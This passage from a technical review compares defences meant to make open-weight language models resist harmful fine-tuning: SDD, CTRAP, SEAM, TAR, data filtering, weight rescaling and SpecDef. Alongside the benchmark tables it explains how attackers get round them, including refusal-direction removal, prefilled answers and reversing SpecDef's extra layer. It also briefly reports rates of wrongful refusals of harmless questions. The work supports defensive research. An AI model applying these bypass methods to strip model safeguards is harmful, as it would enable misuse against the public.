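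An attacker who trains the model to answer harmful requests makes its irrelevant answers to those requests less likely. Chen and colleagues expect this to damage the model's general ability, because the irrelevant answers are examples of good writing. But it may not, since a model could stop answering bullying requests with Rowling's biography and still write the biography when asked.

The SDD paper also includes a theorem that malicious fine-tuning can lower general accuracy under some conditions in a simplified model. The last step of the proof requires the left side of an inequality to be smaller than the right, which is impossible because the left side contains every term on the right plus others that are never negative. The theorem may still be true, but the case for SDD rests on the experiments.

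After an attack with 100 harmful examples, 80% of the answers from the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat received the worst possible harm rating, compared with none from the SDD model. Before the attack, the SDD model scored 47.0% on MMLU and the undefended model scored 46.4%. On the base Llama-2-7B, SDD raised MMLU accuracy from 38.9% to 45.8%, probably because the training taught the model how to answer questions.

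SDD's small initial loss of capability is unsurprising, because its training was so light. Its number of steps (500) multiplied by its learning rate is 0.00025, far below the figures for RepNoise and TAR. When Hossain and colleagues retrained SDD at 40 times the published learning rate, it gave almost no protection.

After malicious fine-tuning, MMLU accuracy fell to 29.3% for the SDD chat model and 25.8% for the plain one, close to guessing. But Chen and colleagues don't report what the same attack did to an undefended model, and harmful fine-tuning can ruin a model even without such a defence. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B lost about 41 points on MMLU-Pro in one attack when they set no limit on capability loss. The attack itself may therefore have caused part of the drop in the SDD models' scores.

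### CTRAP: one step away from repeating "error"

CTRAP (collapse trap) specifies what the ruined model should do. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, train a model to behave normally but to start repeating a fixed word, such as "error", once someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. The training minimises

ℓ(θ; D_align) + λ · ℓ_collapse(θ − α∇ℓ(θ; D_harm); D_general).

- ℓ(θ; D_align) is the ordinary loss on safe answers to harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones.
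- θ − α∇ℓ(θ; D_harm) is the set of weights after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning, with step size α.
- ℓ_collapse is the average of −log p(e | preceding text) over ordinary conversations, D_general, where e is the fixed word. It is low when the model predicts e whatever came before.
- λ sets the weight of the trap.

The second term therefore rewards weights that are one harmful step away from collapse. The paper describes the collapse loss as rising when the trap activates, which contradicts this formula. However, the published outputs show the intended behaviour. For example, one answer begins normally and then repeats "error" to the end.

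Yi and colleagues attacked their models by fine-tuning them on 100 to 500 harmful examples. When they used 500, a classifier rated as harmful 11.3% of the replies from Gemma-2-9B with CTRAP, compared with 65.5% after ordinary safety training. The defence was weaker on Llama-2-7B, where the figures were 30.7% and 52.6%.

The main CTRAP experiments include no general exam, before or after attack. CTRAP is designed for companies that fine-tune models on request, so the experiments measured accuracy after fine-tuning on harmless tasks. Averaged over three models, school arithmetic accuracy was 40.7% with or without the trap. The models without the trap had the same kind of safety training, so they are a good control for the trap's effect. Arithmetic accuracy fell by three points on Qwen2-7B and rose by three on Gemma-2-9B, but with 1,000 questions per test, either change could be due to chance.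 As with T-Vaccine, these scores don't show how well the released model performs before fine-tuning.

A later defence, *Antibody* (2026), also trains on a copy of the model that has taken a harmful step, but it rewards that copy for refusing harmful requests rather than for collapsing.

### SEAM: setting two gradients against each other

SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, has the most direct link between learning harmful data and losing general ability. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. An attacker's training step moves the weights by −ηg_a, where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, the loss on ordinary text becomes

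ℓ_b(θ − ηg_a) ≈ ℓ_b(θ) − η ‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖ cos(g_a, g_b).

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the cosine is negative, and each step that improves harmful answers makes ordinary ones worse. SEAM trains for this by minimising, in outline,

−log ℓ_a + α ℓ_refusal + β cos(g_a, g_b).

The first term makes harmful answers improbable, so an attacker needs more fine-tuning steps and does more damage to the model. The second preserves the model's ability to refuse harmful requests. The third makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the model.

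Under the approximation, the damage from each step is proportional to ‖g_b‖, which is small when a model already fits ordinary text well. A strong trap might therefore require a model that still has room to improve on ordinary text, although Wang and colleagues did not test this.

Reducing the cosine requires second derivatives, which are impractical to compute in full for a model with billions of weights. SEAM estimates their effect by measuring how each gradient changes when the weights shift by a small amount, ε. In a test with only the cosine term, badly chosen values of ε either lowered general scores before the attack or made the model collapse less under attack. The lower initial scores are optimisation damage, because the target stayed the same and only the precision of the estimate changed.

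SEAM uses ordinary text to compute g_b but never trains the model to predict it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), an outside test of SEAM and TAR, notes that this differs from TAR's retain loss. Only the refusal term protects SEAM's general ability. Without it, the model's general scores were close to guessing even before any attack.

### Scores before and after attack

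The table shows SDD's MMLU scores and SEAM's average on four multiple-choice tests: MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag. The attack on SEAM used 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. Chen and colleagues do not report the attack size for the SDD scores.

| Defence | Base model | Undefended, before attack | Defended, before attack | Undefended, after attack | Defended, after attack |
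|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDD | Llama-2-7B | 38.9 | 45.8 | Not reported | 25.8 |
| SDD | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 46.4 | 47.0 | Not reported | 29.3 |
| SEAM | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| SEAM | Qwen2.5-3B | 60.1 | 59.3 | 53.1 | 25.7 |
| SEAM | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.9 | 63.3 | 60.8 | 22.4 |
| SEAM | Llama-3.2-3B | 54.8 | 51.0 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| SEAM | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 55.2 | 57.7 | 26.6 |

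The undefended models kept most of their ability after the attack, so the collapse in the SEAM rows is due to the defence. On Llama-2, the collapse was consistent across 20 random seeds and was worse under stronger attacks. The model's score was 47.9% at the lowest learning rate and about 26% at the two highest. At the lowest rate, the model remained usable but still gave very few harmful answers.

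The initial loss varies much more than the Llama-2 result suggests, from 0.8 points to 6.3. If guessing scores about 25% on all four tests, the Llama-3.1-8B model kept roughly 83% of its above-chance accuracy, which is better than TAR's average of 75% on MMLU but still a substantial loss. A higher learning rate doesn't explain the larger losses on the two Llama 3 models, because Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen models at twice the rate. A greater need for safety training doesn't explain them either, since the smaller Qwen model gave more harmful answers at the start and lost only 0.8 points. Every run used the same type of harmful data, so overlap with the target is an unlikely explanation unless it differs greatly between models.

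The SEAM model wrongly refused 16% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, compared with 24% for the undefended Llama-2 model. RepNoise, by contrast, made the same base model less willing to answer such questions.

All the general tests in the table are multiple-choice. TAR's biosecurity model did tolerably well on MMLU while its written arithmetic collapsed, so these scores can't rule out a similar problem here. Wang and colleagues tested school arithmetic only after fine-tuning the models on it, and the score was then 17.3% with SEAM and 18.8% without. The SEAM model's published refusals are fluent, so its writing probably hasn't broken down completely, but they are little evidence of how well it can reason or program.

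### Giving the trap more weight

A stronger trap doesn't necessarily reduce capability more. In Yi and colleagues' tests of CTRAP, raising the trap's strength, λ, from 0.01 to 1 slightly increased accuracy on film-review sentiment, from 91.3% to 92.9%. But that test is an easy two-way choice, measured after fine-tuning, and probably wouldn't reveal a moderate loss. The defence worked best at λ = 0.1, where 2.2% of replies were harmful after attack. At λ = 1, 12.2% were harmful, perhaps because the trap interfered with the ordinary safety training.

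SEAM's defence takes effect abruptly as its weight, β, increases. With β = 0.0001, an attack at a learning rate of 0.0001 left the model with a general score of 47.3% and a harmfulness score of 67.5%. With β = 0.001, the general score fell to 25.1% and the harmfulness score to zero. Raising β another thousandfold changed little, so a developer has no obvious reason to go beyond the smallest weight that triggers the collapse.

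The weight on refusals, α, has a clearer effect on the initial loss of general capability. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01, which gives the other two terms a hundred times as much relative weight, reduced the general score before attack from 50.4% to 48.5%. At α = 0, the model scored close to chance, so the loss goes from mild to almost complete somewhere between 0.01 and 0. Since the harmful data didn't change, most of that difference must come from how the training balances its terms.

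### TAR's unplanned collapse

TAR can also leave an attacker with a damaged model, although its developers didn't set out to do this. Tamirisa and colleagues found that when TAR withstood an attack, the model's accuracy on the retain set was also low. This is consistent with the very low capability that Dahlgren and Muhamed measured during their attack.

This is probably because TAR's retain loss protects only the unattacked model. Nothing in the objective prevents the attacked model from losing its ability to use ordinary English along with its knowledge of biology.

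TAR's low WMDP scores after attack may therefore partly reflect a collapse in general capability rather than a lasting loss of knowledge about one subject. Such a collapse still protects against misuse. Unlike SEAM on Llama-2, TAR also greatly reduces general capability before any attack.

The collapse doesn't occur in every TAR model. Wang and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-2 and found that the model's general scores were intact before harmful fine-tuning and hardly changed afterwards. Their target was harmful requests in general, so TAR's effect on the attacked model may depend on the target or the loss function.

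### Getting round the trap

Once a SEAM model has collapsed, it is hard to repair. Wang and colleagues trained one for 50 passes over 10,000 further examples, and its general score rose only from 24.5% to 25.8%. But an attacker who has the original weights doesn't need to repair it. They can make another copy and try gentler training settings, so each collapse wastes one training run. The defence protects the model only if no practical attack can restore harmful behaviour without causing a collapse.

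Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the harmfulness score exceeds 10% while the general score stays above 30%. In their main tests, no fine-tuning attack on Llama-2 met both conditions, but two attacks on the Llama 3 models did. One left Llama-3.2-3B with a harmfulness score of 17.5% and a general score of 40.4%, and a gentler one left Llama-3.1-8B at 12.6% and 35.5%. Both successes were weak, since the undefended models reached about 78% harmfulness under the same attacks.

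Attacks that don't fine-tune on harmful data can avoid triggering these defences. One such attack, which edits the weights to remove the direction in the model's activations that controls refusal, succeeded in 98% of cases against SEAM, compared with 99% against the undefended model. Further training on 500 more varied refusals reduced the success rate against SEAM to 36%, but Wang and colleagues give no general capability score for that version. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found a similar weakness in a Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct model with a self-destructive safeguard. The model became much more likely to comply when malicious instructions were combined with a prewritten start to the answer, or when the refusal direction was removed from its activations.

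These defences could also ruin models for people who aren't attackers, because someone who fine-tunes a model to recognise or study abusive text may train it on much the same material as an attacker. When harmful examples made up 20% of an otherwise ordinary dataset, the SEAM model kept a general score of 50.8%, so a small share of such material seems safe. But a researcher whose data consist mostly of harmful answers might trigger the full collapse.

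## Resistance without adversarial training: filtered data and unchanged outputs

A developer can also try to make a model tamper-resistant without training it against simulated attacks. One approach removes hazardous documents from the original training data, so the model never learns the information an attacker wants. Models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning and scored at most 1.8 points lower on MMLU than an unfiltered model. Another approach rewrites the trained model's weights so that fine-tuning is slower but every output stays the same. This need not lower any score, but an attacker who knows about the rewrite can undo it with little effort.

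### Filtering documents about biological threats

Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, the long first stage in which they read general text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. One read ordinary web text, and the others read the same text without documents about biological threats. The filter has two stages:

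1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had drawn from research papers in WMDP's biology forget set. It flags any document that contains at least two of them.
2. A small classifier reads the flagged documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain hazardous knowledge. The program removes those that score above a threshold.

The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document the program flags, which is 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in annealing, a shorter final stage on higher-quality text. The weak filter is the same in the main stage but uses the classifier in annealing, where it removes 5.0% of documents. Every version of the filter needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

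The word list removes much harmless science because it includes terms such as "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells" and "immunosuppressive therapies". On a labelled test set, it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of those it flagged were hazardous. Hazardous documents are much rarer on the web than in that test set, so most of what the strong filter removed was probably harmless.

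The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 biology papers from the forget set. They made two passes through the papers, totalling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps, in 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as defences applied after pretraining. They add that 10,000 steps is not a large number in absolute terms. The harder part for an attacker may be finding suitable text, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

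### General scores for every filter

The table gives the models' scores from the *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* download page of EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The last two columns give accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions, first with the options shown and then with the model rating each answer separately. The lenient classifier uses a higher threshold and removes only 0.9% of documents in the main stage and 2.0% in annealing.

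| Filter in main stage | Filter in annealing | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | WMDP, options shown | WMDP, answers rated separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 36.3 |
| Lenient classifier | Lenient classifier | 44.1 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 55.3 | 38.0 | 29.4 |
| Classifier | Word list | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 | 36.8 | 25.2 |
| Classifier | Classifier | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 | 35.3 | 25.7 |
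| Word list | Classifier (weak filter) | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 34.0 | 26.8 |
| Word list | Word list (strong filter) | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 | 35.4 | 24.4 |

MMLU fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points in all five filtered models. HellaSwag barely changed, and PIQA rose in four of the five. The weak-filter model's average over the four tests is higher than the unfiltered model's, but nearly all of that difference comes from LAMBADA. LAMBADA is a poor guide here because the unfiltered model's own score is 47.1 in one of the preprint's tables and 51.9 in another, and was 63.0 before annealing.

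The strong filter's loss of 1.7 points on MMLU is nearly three times the sampling error of the difference. It could still be chance, because the team trained only one model per filter. Before annealing, the model trained with the word list scored 43.5%, the unfiltered model 42.8% and the model trained with the classifier 41.0%. If missing documents were lowering the score, the word-list model should have scored lowest, because the word list removes the most documents. Separate training runs therefore seem to differ by a point or two regardless of the filter.

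Small losses matter more than they appear to here because these models were already weak, with the unfiltered model scoring only 20 points above guessing on MMLU. The model trained with the strong filter kept 91% of that margin, and the one trained with the weak filter kept over 99%. TAR's biosecurity model kept 70% of a much larger margin.

The filtered models also retained some of the target knowledge. With the answer options shown together, the strong-filter model kept 58% of the unfiltered model's above-chance accuracy on WMDP, even though the team had excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. When the model rated each answer separately, its accuracy fell to chance.

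None of the general tests requires a written answer longer than one word. The models have had no chat training, and EleutherAI warns that they often fall into repetition and don't follow instructions. TAR's biosecurity model lost far more on written arithmetic than on MMLU, so filtered models lack results on the kind of test that best reveals capability loss.

### Ordinary biology

If filtering removes more knowledge than intended, the loss should appear first in harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore scored MMLU's high-school and college biology questions separately. They conclude that filtering has only minor effects on general capability, but they claim no degradation only for abilities unrelated to biology.

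The overall MMLU score can't settle the matter, because those two subjects make up about 3% of the exam. If a model fell to guessing on both, its total would drop by less than a point. The score on those subjects alone is also imprecise, because with about 450 questions, a five-point drop could be due to chance.

Filtering the annealing data with a classifier instead of a word list may avoid some capability loss. The two models that used the word list at that stage scored 43.2% on MMLU, while the three that used a classifier scored between 43.9% and 44.8%. The classifier lets harmless science back in, and for the weak filter the team also replaced the removed documents with flagged ones that the classifier had approved. That could explain the better scores, although five training runs are too few to be sure.

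In another test, the team asked the filtered models 1,000 questions about biological threats and included a research abstract containing the answer in each prompt. The models did well, so they had kept the vocabulary and reasoning needed to follow a technical passage. This is also a weakness in the defense, because an attacker can supply the missing knowledge.

### Post-training defences on the same models

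The team also applied two existing defences to the finished models. One was circuit breaking, their name for the representation rerouting that Che and colleagues tested. The other combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which trains a model against altered activations.

| Training data | Defence added afterwards | MMLU | HellaSwag | WMDP, mean of both formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
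| Unfiltered | None | 44.9 | 55.8 | 39.7 |
| Unfiltered | Circuit breaking | 43.6 | 50.5 | 29.3 |
| Unfiltered | Both | 42.7 | 54.9 | 25.9 |
| Weak filter | None | 44.8 | 55.8 | 30.4 |
| Weak filter | Circuit breaking | 41.5 | 54.4 | 26.1 |
| Weak filter | Both | 43.5 | 55.8 | 26.9 |
| Strong filter | None | 43.2 | 55.9 | 29.9 |
| Strong filter | Circuit breaking | 39.5 | 48.0 | 25.6 |
| Strong filter | Both | 42.1 | 56.2 | 25.9 |

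The defences added to the unfiltered model reduced its general capability at least as much as filtering did, and suppressed the hazardous knowledge more thoroughly. But fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid these defences, while the same fine-tuning left the filtered models' WMDP scores unchanged. The filtered models were therefore more resistant without losing more general capability.

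Circuit breaking did the most damage to the strong-filter model, which had little hazardous knowledge left to suppress. It lowered the model's score on HellaSwag, a benchmark about everyday scenes, by eight points. Adding latent adversarial training removed that loss and left the WMDP scores about the same. Both versions targeted the same knowledge, so the eight-point loss was a side effect of the optimisation.

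One advantage of circuit breaking is that it stopped models trained on filtered data from using a hazardous abstract supplied in the prompt. However, no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

In the conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) explain that they left TAR out of this comparison because it is expensive and delicate to run, and because earlier tests of it had found poor fluency and weak resistance.

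### Why filtering is an imperfect control

Filtering the training data keeps a model ignorant of a subject without adversarial training. It involves no simulated attacker and no conflicting training goals, so any loss of general capability must come from the missing text or from chance differences between runs. In the blog post *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI points out that its models have the same size and settings and differ only in their data, which allows causal claims about filtering.

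However, the data differ in more than one way. To reach the same 550 billion tokens, the filtered models were trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, and the weak filter's replacement documents changed the mix of scientific text. With only one training run per filter, a one-point effect is also hard to distinguish from chance.

The small losses from filtering are evidence that a model doesn't need to know about biological threats to do well on general exams. They don't prove that a developer can remove that knowledge after training, which is when TAR is applied, with equally small losses. In a finished model, the knowledge may already share weights with useful abilities, so removing it could harm those abilities even if never learning it would not.

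The result also does not extend to refusal training. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained without toxic and harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests. They suggest that filtering works against precise facts found in few documents, but not against a tendency to comply with harmful requests, which requires no special knowledge.

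Evidence from other model sizes is mixed. O'Brien and colleagues note that Lee and co-authors reached similar conclusions with models of up to 500 million weights, though the attacks Lee's group tested lasted at most 500 steps. O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that a filtering paper from Anthropic found similar results. But Casper and colleagues report that a filter was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and that filtering has also failed for some niche scientific topics. They add that larger models may learn more from each document and so need more thorough filtering, which could also remove more harmless text.

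### Missing information does not guarantee resistance

Filtering appears to work because the information is absent from the weights. In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, asked whether absence is enough. Rosati had also led the work on RepNoise. The paper defines resistance as the number of steps an attack needs:

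τ(θ) = the smallest t for which E[L(θ_t)] ≤ ε.

Here θ is the released weights, θ_t the weights after t attack steps, L the loss on the attacker's data and ε the loss that would satisfy the attacker. E averages over random choices in the attack, such as the order of the examples. A guarantee of resistance would be a lower bound on τ that holds for every attack in some agreed family.

The main result is that mutual information, measured when the model is released, can't provide such a guarantee. Different sets of weights can produce the same outputs, and so reveal the same information, yet respond differently to fine-tuning. Suppose a model multiplies two weights, u and v. Doubling u and halving v leaves the product unchanged. But under plain gradient descent, the rescaled model trains as if the original u had a quarter of the learning rate and the original v had four times the rate. A guarantee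 based only on information must set the same number of steps for both versions, so that number can't exceed what the faster-training version takes.

That limit matters because recovery is not slow in every version. The paper gives an example in which the information is zero and recovery takes one step. The input x is either 1 or −1, the hazardous task is to output x, and the model outputs a·x. The developer releases it with a = 0, so the output is always zero and contains no information about x. The attacker's loss is ½(a − 1)², whose gradient at a = 0 is −1. One gradient step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model then always outputs the correct answer.

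A second group of weights in the same model can handle useful tasks. The developer trains these weights only on safe data and the attack doesn't change them, so useful performance is the same before and after the attack. The model contains no hazardous information and has lost no general capability, but it has almost no resistance to tampering. An intact general score combined with a complete lack of hazardous knowledge is therefore no evidence that a safeguard will last.

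### A retest of the filtered models

Rosati and colleagues applied this idea to the real models from *Deep Ignorance*. Each attention layer computes how much each earlier word matters for the current one by multiplying two sets of values, called queries and keys. The team multiplied the query weights by a number α and divided the key weights by α, which leaves every output unchanged. They then fine-tuned the models for 293 steps on 1,172 WMDP questions and tested them on another 100. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the median in the third column.

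| Model | α | Steps to 60% accuracy on the training questions (median) | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Strong filter | 1 | 150 | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Strong filter | 8 | 125 | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5 | 42.7 |

Once rescaled, the filtered model learned the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered model, without changing its data or outputs. According to the paper's introduction, filtering may have little or no effect on resistance.

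That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The team didn't test the unfiltered model at α = 8, where it might also have learned faster and kept its lead. They used plain gradient descent at one learning rate, so the attack on the filtered model at α = 1 may have been badly tuned. O'Brien and colleagues also found that choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP questions right, so a model can score well without knowing much biology. Training on over a thousand such questions could teach any model to do this. The original attack used research papers and ran more than thirty times as long, and the retest doesn't show that rescaling would have broken the defence there.

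The retest weakens the case that filtering protects against short attacks. Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this number of steps, and the results support that narrower claim well.

### Slower fine-tuning with the same outputs

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), describes a defense called SpecDef. It slows fine-tuning by increasing the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply its slope changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, a large step overshoots, so the attacker needs a learning rate of about 1/L, where L is the greatest curvature. For the fastest training method that the theory covers, the number of steps grows with the square root of L, so a hundredfold increase in curvature would require about ten times as many steps.

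SpecDef splits a weight matrix W into three factors, W = UΣVᵀ. The diagonal entries of Σ, called singular values, are the amounts by which W stretches its input in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest of them to get Σ̃ and then inserts an extra layer C that cancels the change:

W′ = UΣ̃Vᵀ, C = UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ, and so CW′ = W.

The two layers together do what W did alone, but the large values in W′ raise the curvature. If the curvature is high enough, the usable learning rate becomes so small that the updates have no numerical effect. Changing ten layers of a 20-billion-weight model takes less than 15 seconds.

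In exact arithmetic, SpecDef leaves a model's outputs unchanged, so the model gets the same score on every test and loses no general capability. The definition allows a small error because computers round numbers. The query and key rescaling changed the outputs of the *Deep Ignorance* models only by rounding error.

However, because SpecDef leaves the model's outputs unchanged, it removes no hazardous knowledge. A developer has to suppress that knowledge first and accept any capability loss that results. Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a model already treated with ELM, which lowered MMLU scores by five points in Che and colleagues' comparison. SpecDef also slows fine-tuning on every kind of data, including fine-tuning for harmless purposes. A general benchmark run before fine-tuning would not detect this slowdown.

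The more serious limit is that an attacker can undo the change by multiplying C by W′, which gives back the original matrix. Rosati and colleagues prove more broadly that, for a large class of methods that control the speed of fine-tuning, an attacker with enough knowledge can restore the original speed with an overhead that grows only in proportion to the model's size. They therefore recommend such methods for preventing accidental misuse, not for stopping a determined attacker.

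Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small model, to stop recognising two categories of news. Its accuracy fell almost to chance on those categories and was 96% on the other two. In one run, an attacker needed 280 steps to restore the lost ability. After rescaling the queries and keys with α = 32, the attacker needed 25 steps.

### Possible in principle, harder in practice

Resistance to a particular attack does not logically require capability loss. Rescaling the unfiltered model left its outputs unchanged but raised the number of steps needed to reach the same accuracy from 125 to 225. In a variation on the one-step example, the model outputs a·b·x and the developer releases it with both a and b at zero. Both gradients are then zero, so gradient descent never changes either weight. A separate group of weights could still perform useful tasks with no loss of capability.

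These examples resist tampering only while the attacker follows the expected procedure. An attacker who sees that b is zero can set it to 1 by hand and finish the attack in one step. A defence for released weights has to survive such changes, and it is still unknown whether that requires some loss of capability.

Only measurements can show whether a practical defence avoids the loss. Filtering comes closest among the methods here, because it resisted a long attack with little or no measured loss outside biology. But a developer has to choose it before pretraining begins. The pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance* took place under a computing contract worth $476,000 and produced models that performed well below others their size. A developer with a finished model still has to rely on methods that change its weights.
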